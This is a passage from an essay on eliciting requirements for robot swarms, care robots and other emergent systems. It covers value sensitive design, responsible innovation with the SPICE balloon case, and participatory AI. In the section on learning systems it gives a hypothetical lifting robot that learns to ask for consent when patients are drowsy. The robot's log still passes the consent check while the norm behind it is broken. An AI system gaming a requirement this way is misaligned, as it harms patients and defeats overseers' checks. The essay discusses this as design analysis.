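| Every robot must be retrieved from the bridge. | Yes, but one robot is easy to count | The number collected must equal the number released |
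| It may flag more defects than inspectors can check. | Hardly | A cap on the swarm's total output |

The last three rows restrict what the swarm may do as a group, and none of them requires a forecast of its behaviour. An inspector who releases sixty robots and collects fifty-nine knows that the swarm has failed, even without knowing what the missing robot did. But the paper's summary of how to increase trust contains almost nothing about swarms. It lists transparency, accountability, safety, reliability, ease of maintenance and ease of use.

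The demand for human decisions is weaker than it looks. A person can approve one robot opening a window at a particular moment. But if thirty robots slowly fill a stairwell, there may be no decision to approve, since each robot is only waiting for the one in front. Winfield and colleagues therefore want an interface through which operators can monitor the whole swarm and intervene. Operators could then stop a crowd they had noticed, provided that stopping it didn't make things worse. Hunt and Hauert's stop command also creates a crowd, though a planned one, by sending all the bubblebots to one part of the harbour for collection.

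The storage interviews had a more basic limitation. Interviewees heard a general explanation of swarm robotics but weren't told how the robots would work inside the box. This gave them little chance of predicting what could go wrong, as would describing the care home's robot without mentioning that it learns. The space and warehouse representatives worried that a swarm would be unpredictable, and the large retailer rejected the system outright, partly because no central controller would track at all times where everything was and why. These objections apply to emergence in general, so an engineer can't use them to decide which behaviour to prevent.

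The same people had already described such behaviour when talking about their own work. At the industrial warehouse, traffic jams among the automated vehicles were hard to prevent. At the large retailer, a broken-down robot could block the way and cut off part of the stock. Both remarks come from people with years of experience of many machines in a small space, and both describe how a storage swarm might fail. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues report them as problems of limited space in current processes, so they do not appear among the concerns about the swarm. After describing the box, an analyst could have read the remarks back and asked whether the same things could happen inside it.

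### What operators asked for elsewhere

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes a brainstorming session with firefighters who had used manually flown drones and were considering a system of several semi-autonomous ones. The two main uses they identified were making heat maps of a building, especially its roof, and looking for victims through windows and smoke. The roof mattered because hidden fires had caused roofs to collapse without warning and injured many firefighters. The firefighters had experience with drones and excellent knowledge of the problem, but both uses are tasks, and neither specifies how the drones should behave towards each other.

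In the scenario the researchers then modelled, firefighters notice smoke from another part of the building and enter this into the system, and the drones change their plan on their own. If every drone flew to the new smoke, none would be watching the roof over the crew. Asking about this could have led the firefighters to a requirement on the group, for example that one drone must watch the roof for as long as anyone is under it.

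Requests also change with the scenario and the people. The firefighters consulted in 2020 thought that putting out fires was too complex for robots. *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* (2024) reported on 18.5 hours of interviews with 15 firefighters from around the world, whose most prominent use for a swarm was to patrol high-risk areas for long periods and attack wildfires in the first minutes. The difference may reflect the scenario rather than a change of mind, since the new interviews were about large drones and wildfires, whereas much of the earlier discussion was about buildings with people inside. Still, a developer who had treated the 2020 answer as a general rule for firefighting robots would have ruled out what the later group wanted most.

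### Looking for risks after the workshop

Winfield and colleagues would not rely on a single meeting to find out how a swarm might behave. They build on ethical risk assessment, in which a team lists what could harm people, society or the environment, estimates how likely each harm is and proposes a remedy. The British standard BS 8611 lists 20 kinds of hazard to start from. For a swarm, the team has to go through the list once for the single robot and again for the whole group.

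Their four worked examples are fictional. In one, thirty large drones patrol California and drop extinguishing agents on fires. The assessment gives a high rating to the risk that the drones put out a fire somebody lit on purpose, such as a controlled burn or a barbecue. The proposed remedies are to have a person approve each attack or to let people report safe fires through an app. The 2020 firefighters' request for human decisions is clearly useful here, because a person can approve an attack on a fire. But waiting for approval could delay the drones, and the 2024 firefighters wanted the swarm to act within minutes. A workshop could reasonably spend an afternoon discussing how long the drones should wait for an answer.

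In another example, delivery robots gather on roads or at hospital entrances. The assessment rates collisions and obstructions as a medium risk and recommends designing the swarm so that it does not bunch up. These ratings are judgements made without a swarm to observe, and the assessment acknowledges that this approach may miss risks. It adds to an ordinary workshop by prompting people to think about the group. Someone asked "can the emergent swarm behaviour cause physical harm?" will probably think of a blocked entrance sooner than someone asked whether they trust robots.

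More importantly, the proposed process would bring stakeholders back once they can see how the swarm behaves. They first judge whether the swarm is a good idea, and can reject it. They then help with the requirements and the first risk assessment, and review the risks again after the engineers have tested the design in simulation and with real robots. Once the swarm is in use, a governance board that includes stakeholder representatives watches its data closely and can order changes. This trial period ends when the board judges unexpected behaviour to be rare enough. The process suits emergent behaviour better than a single early workshop, because people can object to a robot-berg once they have seen one in a simulator. Nobody has yet shown that it works, and a board would not prevent the first accident if it met only monthly.

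### From a request to a limit on the whole swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023) offers a way to turn "Don't get in the way" into something a tester can check. It is a six-stage process for building evidence that a swarm's emergent behaviour is safe. Engineers define the swarm's task and surroundings, set safety requirements, specify the data and tests, design the behaviour, verify it, and try it in realistic conditions, returning to earlier stages whenever a problem appears. The example is a swarm that stores and returns coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

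One of the cloakroom hazards is that robots block an important path, which is very close to the firefighters' worry about obstacles. AERoS did not draw on the Bristol request, and the paper describes no role for cloakroom staff or guests in setting the requirements. But the two examples can be combined to show what turning a stakeholder's request into a requirement involves.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
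| Request | The swarm must not become an obstacle to people. |
| Hazard | Robots block an important path. |
| Measure | The share of robots standing still outside the delivery area |
| Limit | At most 10 per cent at any time, where "standing still" means not having moved for 10 seconds |

The limit is s(t)/N ≤ 0.10, where N is the number of robots and s(t) is the number standing still outside the delivery area at time t. In a swarm of fifty, at most five robots may be standing still outside that area at once. The limit applies whether they have flat batteries, are queuing, or are waiting for each other to move, so nobody has to predict the cause. Engineers can model a robot as moving between a few states, such as carrying, waiting and searching, with a probability for each change, and calculate how long robots are likely to stand still. They can also count the stationary robots in a simulation.

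However, the limit doesn't capture the whole request. It allows five robots scattered along the walls of a hall, where they bother nobody, but it also allows five in the only doorway, where they could trap everyone inside. Another AERoS requirement is that every robot outside the delivery area must move at least once every 100 seconds. Under that rule, the five could still block the door for a minute and a half and then move only slightly.

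A better limit would specify a place. For example, the swarm might have to keep at least 1.2 metres of every exit clear, and never block that space for longer than five seconds. Firefighters are the right people to correct both numbers, because they know how much room two people need to carry a third. The robots could also follow this rule more easily. In AERoS, a robot can exchange data only with others within five metres, so it can't tell what share of the swarm is standing still, but it can see whether a nearby door is clear.

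Another of the example limits shows why users should see the numbers. It allows the whole swarm, when nothing is faulty, to come within two metres of a person at most ten times in 1,000 seconds. If handing over each coat counts as one approach, the swarm can return 36 coats an hour. Returning coats to 50 guests would take almost an hour and a half, and returning them to 10,000 guests would take more than eleven days. The limit could still be workable, since the robots could put a coat down and withdraw before its owner steps forward, but anyone who has worked in a cloakroom at closing time would have asked about it.

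Abeywickrama and Wilson had a safety engineer review their requirements and checked all but one in a simulation of a laboratory four metres square. Robots must slow down within three metres of a guest, and a guest in the middle of that room is less than three metres from every robot, so the rule applies to all of them at once. Tests in such a room can show that the requirements are measurable, but not how a swarm behaves in a hall with a crowd at one end, where robots travel fast for most of the way and then all slow down in the same place.

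### Has anyone followed a swarm into the field?

No published study appears to have compared what people asked for in a workshop with what the finished swarm did. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in use when they wrote their paper. The law is one obstacle to using swarms, and *Conceptual design of a wildfire emergency response system* describes drone rules as still very restrictive about autonomy and self-organisation.

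Related projects have done parts of what a fair test would require. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports on a Swiss project that moved from collecting ideas to testing prototype drones during the exercises of two volunteer fire departments. That is the right sequence, but the trials were mainly about how firefighters and bystanders get on with drones, not about behaviour emerging among many of them. Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* describes a team of five drones that one operator can control. Five drones under one operator may show little emergent behaviour, and a fair test would still need a record of what people had asked for beforehand.

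The University of Bristol has come closest. In *ULTRA-SWARM*, Georgios Tzoumas, a doctoral student there, describes spending a year talking to firefighters around the world before he designed any swarm algorithms. In September 2026, a swarm of autonomous drones from the university won $500,000 in the XPRIZE Wildfire competition (Attwood, 2026, *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response*). The award is good evidence that the drones can be useful against a fire, but it doesn't show whether the firefighters' worries were the right ones.

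The competition also showed that drone fleets can still fail at basic tasks. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that nobody won the grand prize, and that on one day of the finals in Alaska the defence company Anduril's fleet failed to detect either of its first two test fires. Any firefighter in the 2020 groups could have named that failure in advance, since they had asked above all for robots that work when deployed. Testing whether they also foresaw the emergent failures would require flight records that show where the drones bunched up, what they left unwatched and whom they obstructed.

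## Value sensitive design: from values to design requirements

The Bristol researchers asked people what they would want from a robot swarm. Value sensitive design starts instead with what matters to people, which they can discuss before anyone describes a machine. A care-home resident who has never heard of a lifting robot can still say that she doesn't want strangers to see her undressed.

Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed value sensitive design since the 1980s, at first for computer systems. They use "values" for what people find important in life, especially morally. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, warns that what people find important is not always morally valuable. Some people think it important to treat other races differently, and designers shouldn't build that into their designs. Designers therefore have to scrutinise the values they collect, ideally with the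 people who hold them.

### Three investigations

Suppose a hospital ward wants a robot that lifts patients from bed to chair. Designers using Friedman's method carry out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the robot will affect and which values are at stake, and define terms such as "dignity". In the empirical investigation, they watch nurses lift patients, and they interview both groups. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular designs help or hinder those values, and might discover that the robot's arms push up the patient's gown.

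The team can do these in any order and repeat them. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) notes that trying out a prototype may reveal conflicts between values that the earlier work missed. The gown problem is an example, because a patient can value modesty without foreseeing that a robot arm will catch on a cotton gown.

Friedman's method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect ones, who are affected by it without using it. On the ward, the nurse and the patient are direct stakeholders, and the patient in the next bed is an indirect one. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of elicitation would leave out the patient in the next bed.

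Van de Poel reproduces a list of 17 tools for this work. They include value scenarios, which are short stories about future use, and the Envisioning Cards, which prompt a design team to think about stakeholders, values, the passage of time and what happens if the technology becomes widespread. But someone on the team still has to think of the specific problem, such as the forty robots waiting for two lifts.

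### From dignity to something a tester can check

A value such as dignity is hard to test directly. Van de Poel's values hierarchy puts values at the top, design requirements at the bottom, and norms between them, which state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. A team can work down from a value, or start from a requirement and ask why they want it, which can uncover a value that nobody had mentioned.

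The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe has adapted value sensitive design to care robots. In the adapted method, described in *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016), the researcher first describes how carers do a task without the robot, then describes the robot, and then compares the task with and without it. The comparison covers four things that the political theorist Joan Tronto considers essential to care: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and the response of the person who receives the care.

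In the slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe applies this to lifting patients. With a mechanical hoist, the nurse works a remote control and the patient hangs too high for eye contact. RI-MAN, an autonomous robot from Japan, does the whole lift without human touch. HAL is an exoskeleton that takes some of the weight while the nurse wearing it holds the patient.

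Van Wynsberghe favours HAL in hospitals and nursing homes because patients come to trust a nurse during lifting and bathing, and they need that trust later to take their medicine and be honest about their symptoms. The answer may be different in a private home. Van Wynsberghe reaches this design conclusion without forecasting how RI-MAN might malfunction, but it does depend on a forecast that patients who learn to trust a robot will trust the nurse less. The slides raise this as a question and give no measurements.

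If the ward chooses an autonomous robot anyway, part of its values hierarchy might look like this.

| Level | Statement | What it takes for granted about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Patients keep their dignity. | Nothing |
| Norm | Nobody may move patients who have not agreed, or expose them to people outside the care team. | It moves people. |
| Requirement | The robot starts a lift only after the patient has said yes. | It can recognise a yes, and a lift has a clear beginning. |
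| Requirement | The robot stops within one second when the patient says "stop". | Stopping halfway is safe. |
| Requirement | The robot lifts only while the curtain is closed. | Patients are exposed because people look in, not because of how the robot holds them. |

The norm already applies to nurses, so the ward can discuss it without knowing any robotics. Each requirement adds a guess about the machine, and some of the guesses are poor. A nurse who hears "stop" halfway to the chair sets the patient down on the nearest safe surface, but a robot that meets the second requirement leaves the patient hanging in the air. The curtain requirement also fails to address the patient's gown.

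Changing the type of robot changes the requirements too. If the nurse wears HAL, the nurse asks for consent and closes the curtain, so the first and third requirements are no longer needed. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) likewise argue that robotic care can support or threaten dignity, depending on whether the robot does the caring, assists a carer or follows a remote operator.

The ward could instead write an outcome limit, a requirement that forbids a result whatever behaviour produces it. For example, it could require that nobody outside the care team sees a patient uncovered during a lift. The limit applies whether the cause is the gown, the curtain or something nobody has thought of. It is harder to check, since an observer or a camera on the ward would also see the patient, but the hospital could test it with volunteers wearing gowns over their clothes.

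### What people know without knowing the system

The argument for starting from values is that people know what matters to them, even if they aren't experts on robots. A patient who says "I don't want people to see me like that" has identified a harm without specifying a mechanism or trigger. A software update doesn't make that statement wrong, and it will go out of date much more slowly than a prediction about the robot's behaviour.

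*From care practices to speculative vignettes* (Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. The researchers asked ten care workers and residents in Austria what good care means, and the answers included trust that grows out of routine and carers looking after themselves. The participants could give these answers without understanding robots. But care workers often began by saying that good care depends on the person and the task, so even their values were easier to discuss with a concrete case. The researchers, rather than the participants, then wrote the stories about robots in care.

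Agreement on a value can also hide disagreement about what to build. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a master's thesis written inside a Dutch robotics company, Landuyt (2026) found that nurses and engineers used the same words for different things. Engineers considered a robot responsive if it clicked when somebody pressed a button, while nurses meant that the patient felt acknowledged. These definitions came from one project with only four engineers, but a workshop that recorded "the robot must be responsive" would have satisfied both groups without settling which meaning to design for.

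People who understand each other perfectly can still want incompatible things from the same value. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy for a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it early. If it means control, the app has to record what each user has agreed to share. If it means that information stays where it belongs, the app needs rules, such as one that lets a doctor but not an employer see a diagnosis. An app designed for secrecy would delete data that one designed for control might let a user keep. The same problem arises with dignity on the ward, where one patient may want a nurse to hold her hand throughout the lift and another may want nobody in the room.

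Values can also change once people live with a technology. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022), which summarises work with Olya Kudina, says that new technologies may themselves cause such changes. *Design for values* gives the example of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera. People felt that it intruded on them even when it was not recording, so designers who had thought about privacy of information also had to think about privacy of space. The chapter distinguishes five kinds of change, and the lifting robot could encounter all five.

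| What changes | How it might affect the lifting robot |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges in society. | The hospital starts to count the waste from the robot's disposable covers. |
| An existing value becomes relevant. | The robot begins to store patients' weights, which makes privacy an issue. |
| One value gains weight against another. | During an epidemic, avoiding infection matters more than human touch. |
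| People understand a value differently. | Patients who wanted a nurse to hold them come to prefer that nobody sees them. |
| The same value needs different requirements. | New soft arms make the old limit on grip force meaningless. |

The fourth row is the difficult case for elicitation. The patients answered honestly before the robot arrived, but using it changed their answer, so a better question in the first workshop would not have helped.

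Van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) therefore proposes that designers make systems adaptable, flexible and robust. On the ward, staff should be able to switch between "nurse present" and "nurse outside" without buying another robot. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open and has the same limit, because the early designers must choose which options to keep. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, van de Poel gives the internet as an example of a missed option, because its designers built it to store information forever and people now want information to be deleted.

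### When the system keeps learning

A learning system can drift away from people's values even when those values stay the same. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) explain this with an imaginary tax office that wants to use a neural network to pick out returns for fraud checks.

The office values freedom from bias, so it forbids the network to use ethnicity. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, so it forbids those too. But the network may still copy biases from the civil servants whose decisions it learns from. It may also develop a bias of its own if it is trained on records of which checks uncovered fraud. People might then say the network follows a biased rule, although no engineer wrote the rule and no single part of the network contains it. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it comes from how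 the network learned, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it. They say the system can "disembody" the values its designers put in.

Their technical remedy is to make the network optimise for fairness as well as finding fraud. The office could also cap the difference between groups in how often it investigates honest taxpayers. Unlike the ban on postcodes, this cap would apply however the network reached its choices. But to check whether it was meeting the cap, the office would need to know or estimate people's ethnicity, which it may have good reasons not to do.

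A system can also keep passing the test for a requirement after it has stopped following the norm behind it. Suppose the lifting robot is allowed to choose when to ask for consent and learns to ask when patients agree fastest. It might end up asking in the half hour after they take their sleeping tablets. The log would still show a yes before every lift, but a drowsy patient's yes is not what the nurses meant by agreement. A sharp fall in refusals would be a clue, but refusals might also fall because patients have come to trust the robot, so somebody would have to ask them.

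Umbrello and van de Poel change the method in three ways. They add existing AI principles as norms, such as testing a system in small steps before releasing it widely. They separate values that engineers should promote as far as they can from values they must respect as limits. On the ward, getting patients out of bed would be a value to promote and consent a value to respect, so the benefit to a patient could never justify lifting them by force. Finally, they extend the process over the system's whole life, with monitoring and redesign after release.

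Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate this with a German app that collected health data from smartwatches during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sixty Dutch scientists and experts had warned their government that a tracing app might make people feel safe and keep less distance. Umbrello and van de Poel think such effects on behaviour are very hard to predict without a trial, and recommend a series of increasingly large trials, as with new drugs. They worked through the German app only after its release, so the example shows how to follow the steps but doesn't test whether they prevent anything. They also don't say how far a system must drift before its owners have to redesign it, or who could make them.

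### Whose values, and what happens when they clash

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that, in theory, everyone on Earth could be an indirect stakeholder, and the method leaves researchers to decide who comes first. The same paper warns that unexamined intuitions about whom to include have done severe harm, often to groups that were already marginalised. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for giving priority to indirect stakeholders who feel strong effects and to large groups who feel moderate ones. The rule is sensible, but using it requires predicting those effects. So although the method spares participants from predicting the system's behaviour, its organisers must still predict some of it to decide whom to invite.

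Critics also disagree about how much the method should assume. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports Noëmi Manders-Huits's complaint that the method cannot tell moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims" and needs an explicit ethical theory. Other critics think it already assumes too many universal values. Friedman and colleagues suggest thirteen values for information systems, including privacy, trust, calmness and courtesy. Their list omits dignity, so a team that relied on it could have missed the value that matters most in lifting.

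Van Wynsberghe answers Manders-Huits by supplying care ethics as the theory. This gives designers a basis for argument, but a theory can also overlook things that matter. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes extending van Wynsberghe's version because robots may also affect the emotional work that carers do and how far others exploit it. Vetter and colleagues set the four care values aside and let participants name their own. Van de Poel prefers not to tie the method to a single moral theory, since people disagree about values and may be unsure of their own. An empirical study, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), found that different ethical theories led people to see different things in the same technology, which supports using several theories.

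Umbrello and van de Poel combine a list with elicitation. The list covers familiar problems that participants forget to mention, and participants can add ones its writers never considered. This is probably the best available answer, although the list and the participants can both miss the same problem.

The method has no fixed rule for resolving conflicts between values. Van de Poel describes four strategies without ranking them. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, reinterpret them so that they no longer conflict, or invent something new. The Dutch storm barrier in the Oosterschelde is an example of invention. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, the original plan was a closed dam, which would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After fishermen and environmental groups objected,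 engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. For lifting patients, Kurata, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch*, experimented with a machine that supplies power while the carer and the patient stay in contact.

When stakeholders disagree, a team can use value dams and flows. A flow is a feature that most people welcome, so the team includes it. A dam is a feature that some people strongly oppose, and *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) explains that opposition from even a small percentage can be enough to remove it. This protects minorities better than a vote or a negotiation, in which van de Poel expects powerful stakeholders to do well. But people can only veto a feature that someone has shown them. The patients could have blocked "the robot asks for consent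 at bedtime" if it had been on a list of features, but the robot learned this behaviour later, so no list would have included it.

### Designs made with and without the method

Evidence that value sensitive design produces better systems is scarce. Van de Poel finds few good examples of projects that applied such methods from start to finish, addressed several values and then underwent systematic evaluation. There is also no good way to check whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended. Vetter and colleagues knew of no earlier empirical study that followed van Wynsberghe's version of the method. No one appears to have compared similar teams on the same task, some using the method and some not.

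The closest example is Landuyt's thesis, which used a values hierarchy to choose how a robot should move through corridors. Landuyt translated the value of responsiveness into a norm that people should be able to tell from the robot's movements where it is going. This led to software that signals early which side the robot will pass on. Landuyt compared it with the standard navigation software, using videos and interviews with 20 people. Seven were care workers, three were engineers, and at most two represented the people receiving care.

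In ordinary corridor scenes, the hospital participants preferred the standard robot because it kept its lane and was predictable. The care home participants preferred the robot derived from care values because it made way for residents. In an emergency, both groups preferred the robot derived from care values. These results compare two pieces of navigation software more than two methods, since a team unfamiliar with value sensitive design could have picked the same software.

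The thesis is more convincing about how values get lost when they are translated into a design. In the code that Landuyt inherited, a fixed weight of 11 rewarded the robot for keeping to its chosen passing side, and a weight of 2 rewarded progress towards its goal. Landuyt reads this as valuing politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency, though this is only a rough reading because the two terms may not use the same scale. No nurse or patient had chosen these numbers, and changing them meant editing the source code. The software meant to be considerate also often took the robot within 45 centimetres of people, a distance the thesis classifies as intimate.

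Landuyt concludes that hospitals and care homes need different robot settings. In one table in the thesis, the robot should pass close to people in the hospital and stay farther from them in the care home, but a later summary of the same guidelines lists the larger safety margin for the hospital.

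## Responsible innovation: anticipating, including and responding

Umbrello and van de Poel want designers to keep monitoring a learning system after its release, but they don't say who could make its owners redesign it. Responsible innovation, an approach to research policy that emerged in the 2010s, makes readiness to change course part of its method. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who developed its best-known framework, defined responsible innovation in 2013 as looking after the future by jointly steering today's research and innovation. According to *Exploring inclusion in UK agricultural robotics development* (Ayris, Jackman and colleagues, 2024), the approach responds to failures such as genetically modified food, which Europeans rejected in the 1990s after developers left public opinion out of early discussions.

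### Four dimensions and a funder's version

The framework has four dimensions, which can be illustrated by a hospital considering delivery robots. Anticipation means considering possible consequences, such as forty robots queuing for two lifts. Inclusion means involving as many kinds of people as possible, including porters and patients as well as managers. Reflexivity means that developers examine the setting they work in and their assumptions, such as that late pharmacy deliveries call for a robot rather than another porter. Responsiveness is the capacity to change course based on findings from the other three, even if that means abandoning the robots.

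Anticipation doesn't require a forecast. Suppose the hospital's managers ask what they would do if the robots blocked both lifts. They could discover that nobody on the night shift is allowed to switch a robot off without knowing how likely such a blockage is. Even a thorough discussion will miss some consequences, so the hospital also has to notice those later and be able to act on them. Anticipation prepares people to respond, and it loses most of its value if they can't.

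The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, uses a version of responsible innovation called AREA, which stands for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The University of St Andrews' planning guide for researchers, *Responsible Research and Innovation/AREA*, includes the instruction "Do not seek to predict". Under the guide, researchers should explore economic, social and environmental effects that might otherwise go unnoticed.

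This work starts with the funding application. According to the University of Reading's *Ethics and Responsible Research*, reviewers score applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, on their approach to responsible research. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* recommends at least one review halfway through the project and another at the end. The team should then act on the reviews' recommendations and apply AREA to the next phase.

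EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* doesn't prescribe a checklist, because different fields may need different approaches, and it acknowledges that detailed consideration is sometimes premature. This flexibility makes sense for a funder of such varied research, but it means a team can hold both reviews, find a problem and still decide for itself how much to change.

### The SPICE balloon

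EPSRC went further with SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which the British research councils commissioned in 2010. Its researchers studied whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight. One way to get them there would be through a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a giant helium balloon. The team wanted to test a one-kilometre version that would pump only fresh water, mainly to see how the pipe and balloon moved in the wind.

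The test posed no major risk to people or the environment, but campaigners objected fiercely. In an open letter, a group of organisations argued that the test would signal that Britain was preparing an alternative to cutting emissions. EPSRC had held back the test's funding on peer reviewers' recommendation, as Parkhill and Pidgeon explain in their report on the project's public workshops. To get the money, the team had to pass a stage gate, a review of whether a project may enter its next phase. The gate's five criteria included safety, communication with the public, continuing review of the project's wider implications, and an understanding of public and stakeholder views.

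*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes public workshops held in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, each lasting a day and a half, with 32 participants in all. A recruitment agency approached people in public places and told them only that they would discuss responses to climate change. On the first day, participants learned about geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, and four ways of doing it, including the 20-kilometre pipe. On the second, they heard about the SPICE test, wrote down their questions and put them to an engineer from the project.

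Pidgeon and colleagues considered the question-writing the most important activity of the workshop. Some participants asked whether the gas in the balloon could burn, and mentioned the Hindenburg. Others asked why anyone would test a delivery system before knowing whether the particles worked, or what the team could learn from a one-kilometre pipe about one twenty times as long. By the end, almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere.

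In June 2011, the stage-gate panel decided that the team had met the public part of the engagement criterion but had not yet met all the others. The panel told the team to consult stakeholders such as environmental groups, which the workshops had left out by design. It also gave the team further work based on some of the participants' concerns.

| What participants asked | What came of it |
|---|---|
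| Is the test safe for people nearby and for aircraft? | The team had already prepared a risk assessment. |
| Will local people hear about it? | The panel told the team to draw on the workshops in planning how to inform them. |
| What happens after the test? | The panel told the team to keep its review of risks, ethics and social effects up to date. |
| Is anyone working on international rules? | The project's leader later gave the lack of agreed rules as a reason for cancelling the test. |
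| Will somebody make money from this? | A patent application came to light and helped to end the test. |

The team called the test off in 2012. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* reports that the leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, cited the lack of international agreement on how to govern such research and a patent application for the delivery system, which two team members had filed before SPICE began. The rest of the team learned of the application about a year into the project. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* gives a more immediate reason, that EPSRC had not opened the gate, and explains, "It's their money". The accounts are compatible, since the patent dispute broke out while the gate was still shut.

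The participants did fairly well by the test of harm, mechanism and trigger. Several distrusted commercial involvement without being prompted, so they identified the harm, though patents hardly came up. But the patent application was foreseeable, because two people on the project knew about it. Pidgeon and colleagues even list "Who owns it?" among the important questions for early public engagement. The panel could have found out by requiring every team member to declare any patents. Scientific American's *Canceled* says there was no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly, but quotes a mentor from the meeting that produced SPICE who was unhappy that nobody had disclosed the application.

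The gate kept the test on the ground while these questions were open because EPSRC controlled the money. But it came late. Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* in 2011 that the framework should have existed before anyone conceived the project. Watson quoted them on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), and added that the team had needed clearer signals that EPSRC was likely to impose the gate. British funders have since returned to the subject. In ARIA's *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (May 2025), the oversight committee of a new research programme congratulated the funded teams. A year later, after another public dialogue, Britain's environmental research council, NERC (2026), still listed a framework for research on reflecting sunlight as something it intended to develop with ARIA and the government.

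### What a scenario workshop produces

The SPICE participants had a real proposal to question, but when a system doesn't exist yet, organisers often give people a scenario, a short story or description of a possible future. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers from the past decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The number of these papers rose from about two a year before 2021 to 15 in 2024.

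The workshops vary in who writes the story. In a study of smart-home security, researchers proposed a future and social housing tenants adapted it to their own homes, then imagined living in it. Journalists explored a tool for detecting deepfakes by playing a game in the style of Dungeons and Dragons. In other studies, researchers turned participants' conversations into stories. Two teams used language models to write the scenarios.

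Concrete stories seem to help people think of harms. A participant in one of the AI studies said that clients hated how abstract other ethics tools were, and wondered why nobody had worked this way before. But these workshops end with stories and reactions, and someone still has to extract requirements from them. "The robot kept asking Mum about her tablets while she was on the phone to me" is a good scenario for the care home, but an analyst has to decide whether it calls for a rule about telephone calls, a limit on the number of prompts or a way for the resident to silence the robot.

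Analysts may never see some of the most useful material. One study in the review looked at developers filling in model cards, which are documents that report how a trained model performs. Filling in the cards led the developers to discuss the ethics of their decisions, but they wrote down only the decisions they considered ethical, so later readers would not have learned about the doubtful ones.

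Only ten of the 59 papers aimed mainly to anticipate threats. Another 22 mainly gathered people's needs and values, and 12 set out to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures. Barnett and colleagues counted aims, authors and methods but did not compare the imagined threats with what happened later, so the growing number of studies doesn't show that scenarios help people foresee failures.

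### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks imagined futures can do damage even when careful people use them. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticises the debate about using nanotechnology to overcome people's physical and mental limits. In Nordmann's view, both supporters and opponents first imagine an incredible future and then argue over whether to welcome it.

Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* describes how a writer begins with "if molecular nanotechnology is possible", sets out what would follow, and soon treats those consequences as a problem that demands attention now. But "if A, then B" gives nobody a reason to worry about B until someone has shown that A is at all likely. Nordmann also objects that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", and that people who use it on remote possibilities have less for what is already happening.

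The usual reply is that scenarios are meant to test plans, not to forecast. Barnett and colleagues likewise say that scenarios help people consider the uncertainties they may face. A hospital holds fire drills without expecting a fire, and a drill that reveals a locked exit is useful even if the building never burns. Similarly, the care home could ask who would notice if the robot began waking residents, and how long that would take. If the problem would go unnoticed until a resident's daughter visited at the weekend, the plan needs changing whether or not the robot ever wakes anyone.

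This reply works best when the remedy is cheap or the possible harm is severe. It works less well when people use a scenario to decide whether to build something at all, because that decision depends on how likely the imagined future is. A vivid story can make that future seem more likely without adding any evidence.

SPICE provides some evidence for both sides. After a day of discussion about altering the planet's climate, participants disliked that distant plan but accepted the test, which used a hose full of water. Nordmann might have expected the discussion to turn them against the test as well. But the participants, the funder and the campaigners all focused heavily on what the technology might become, and did not discuss a patent application that already existed.

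### What happens after the meeting

A good scenario has no effect unless somebody acts on it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examines how much influence participants had in 80 published AI projects that described themselves as participatory. It distinguishes four levels of influence: developers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing options, collaborate with them on designs, or let them own the process and decide its outcome. Most of the 80 projects only consulted participants.

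| What stakeholders could do | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help to set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

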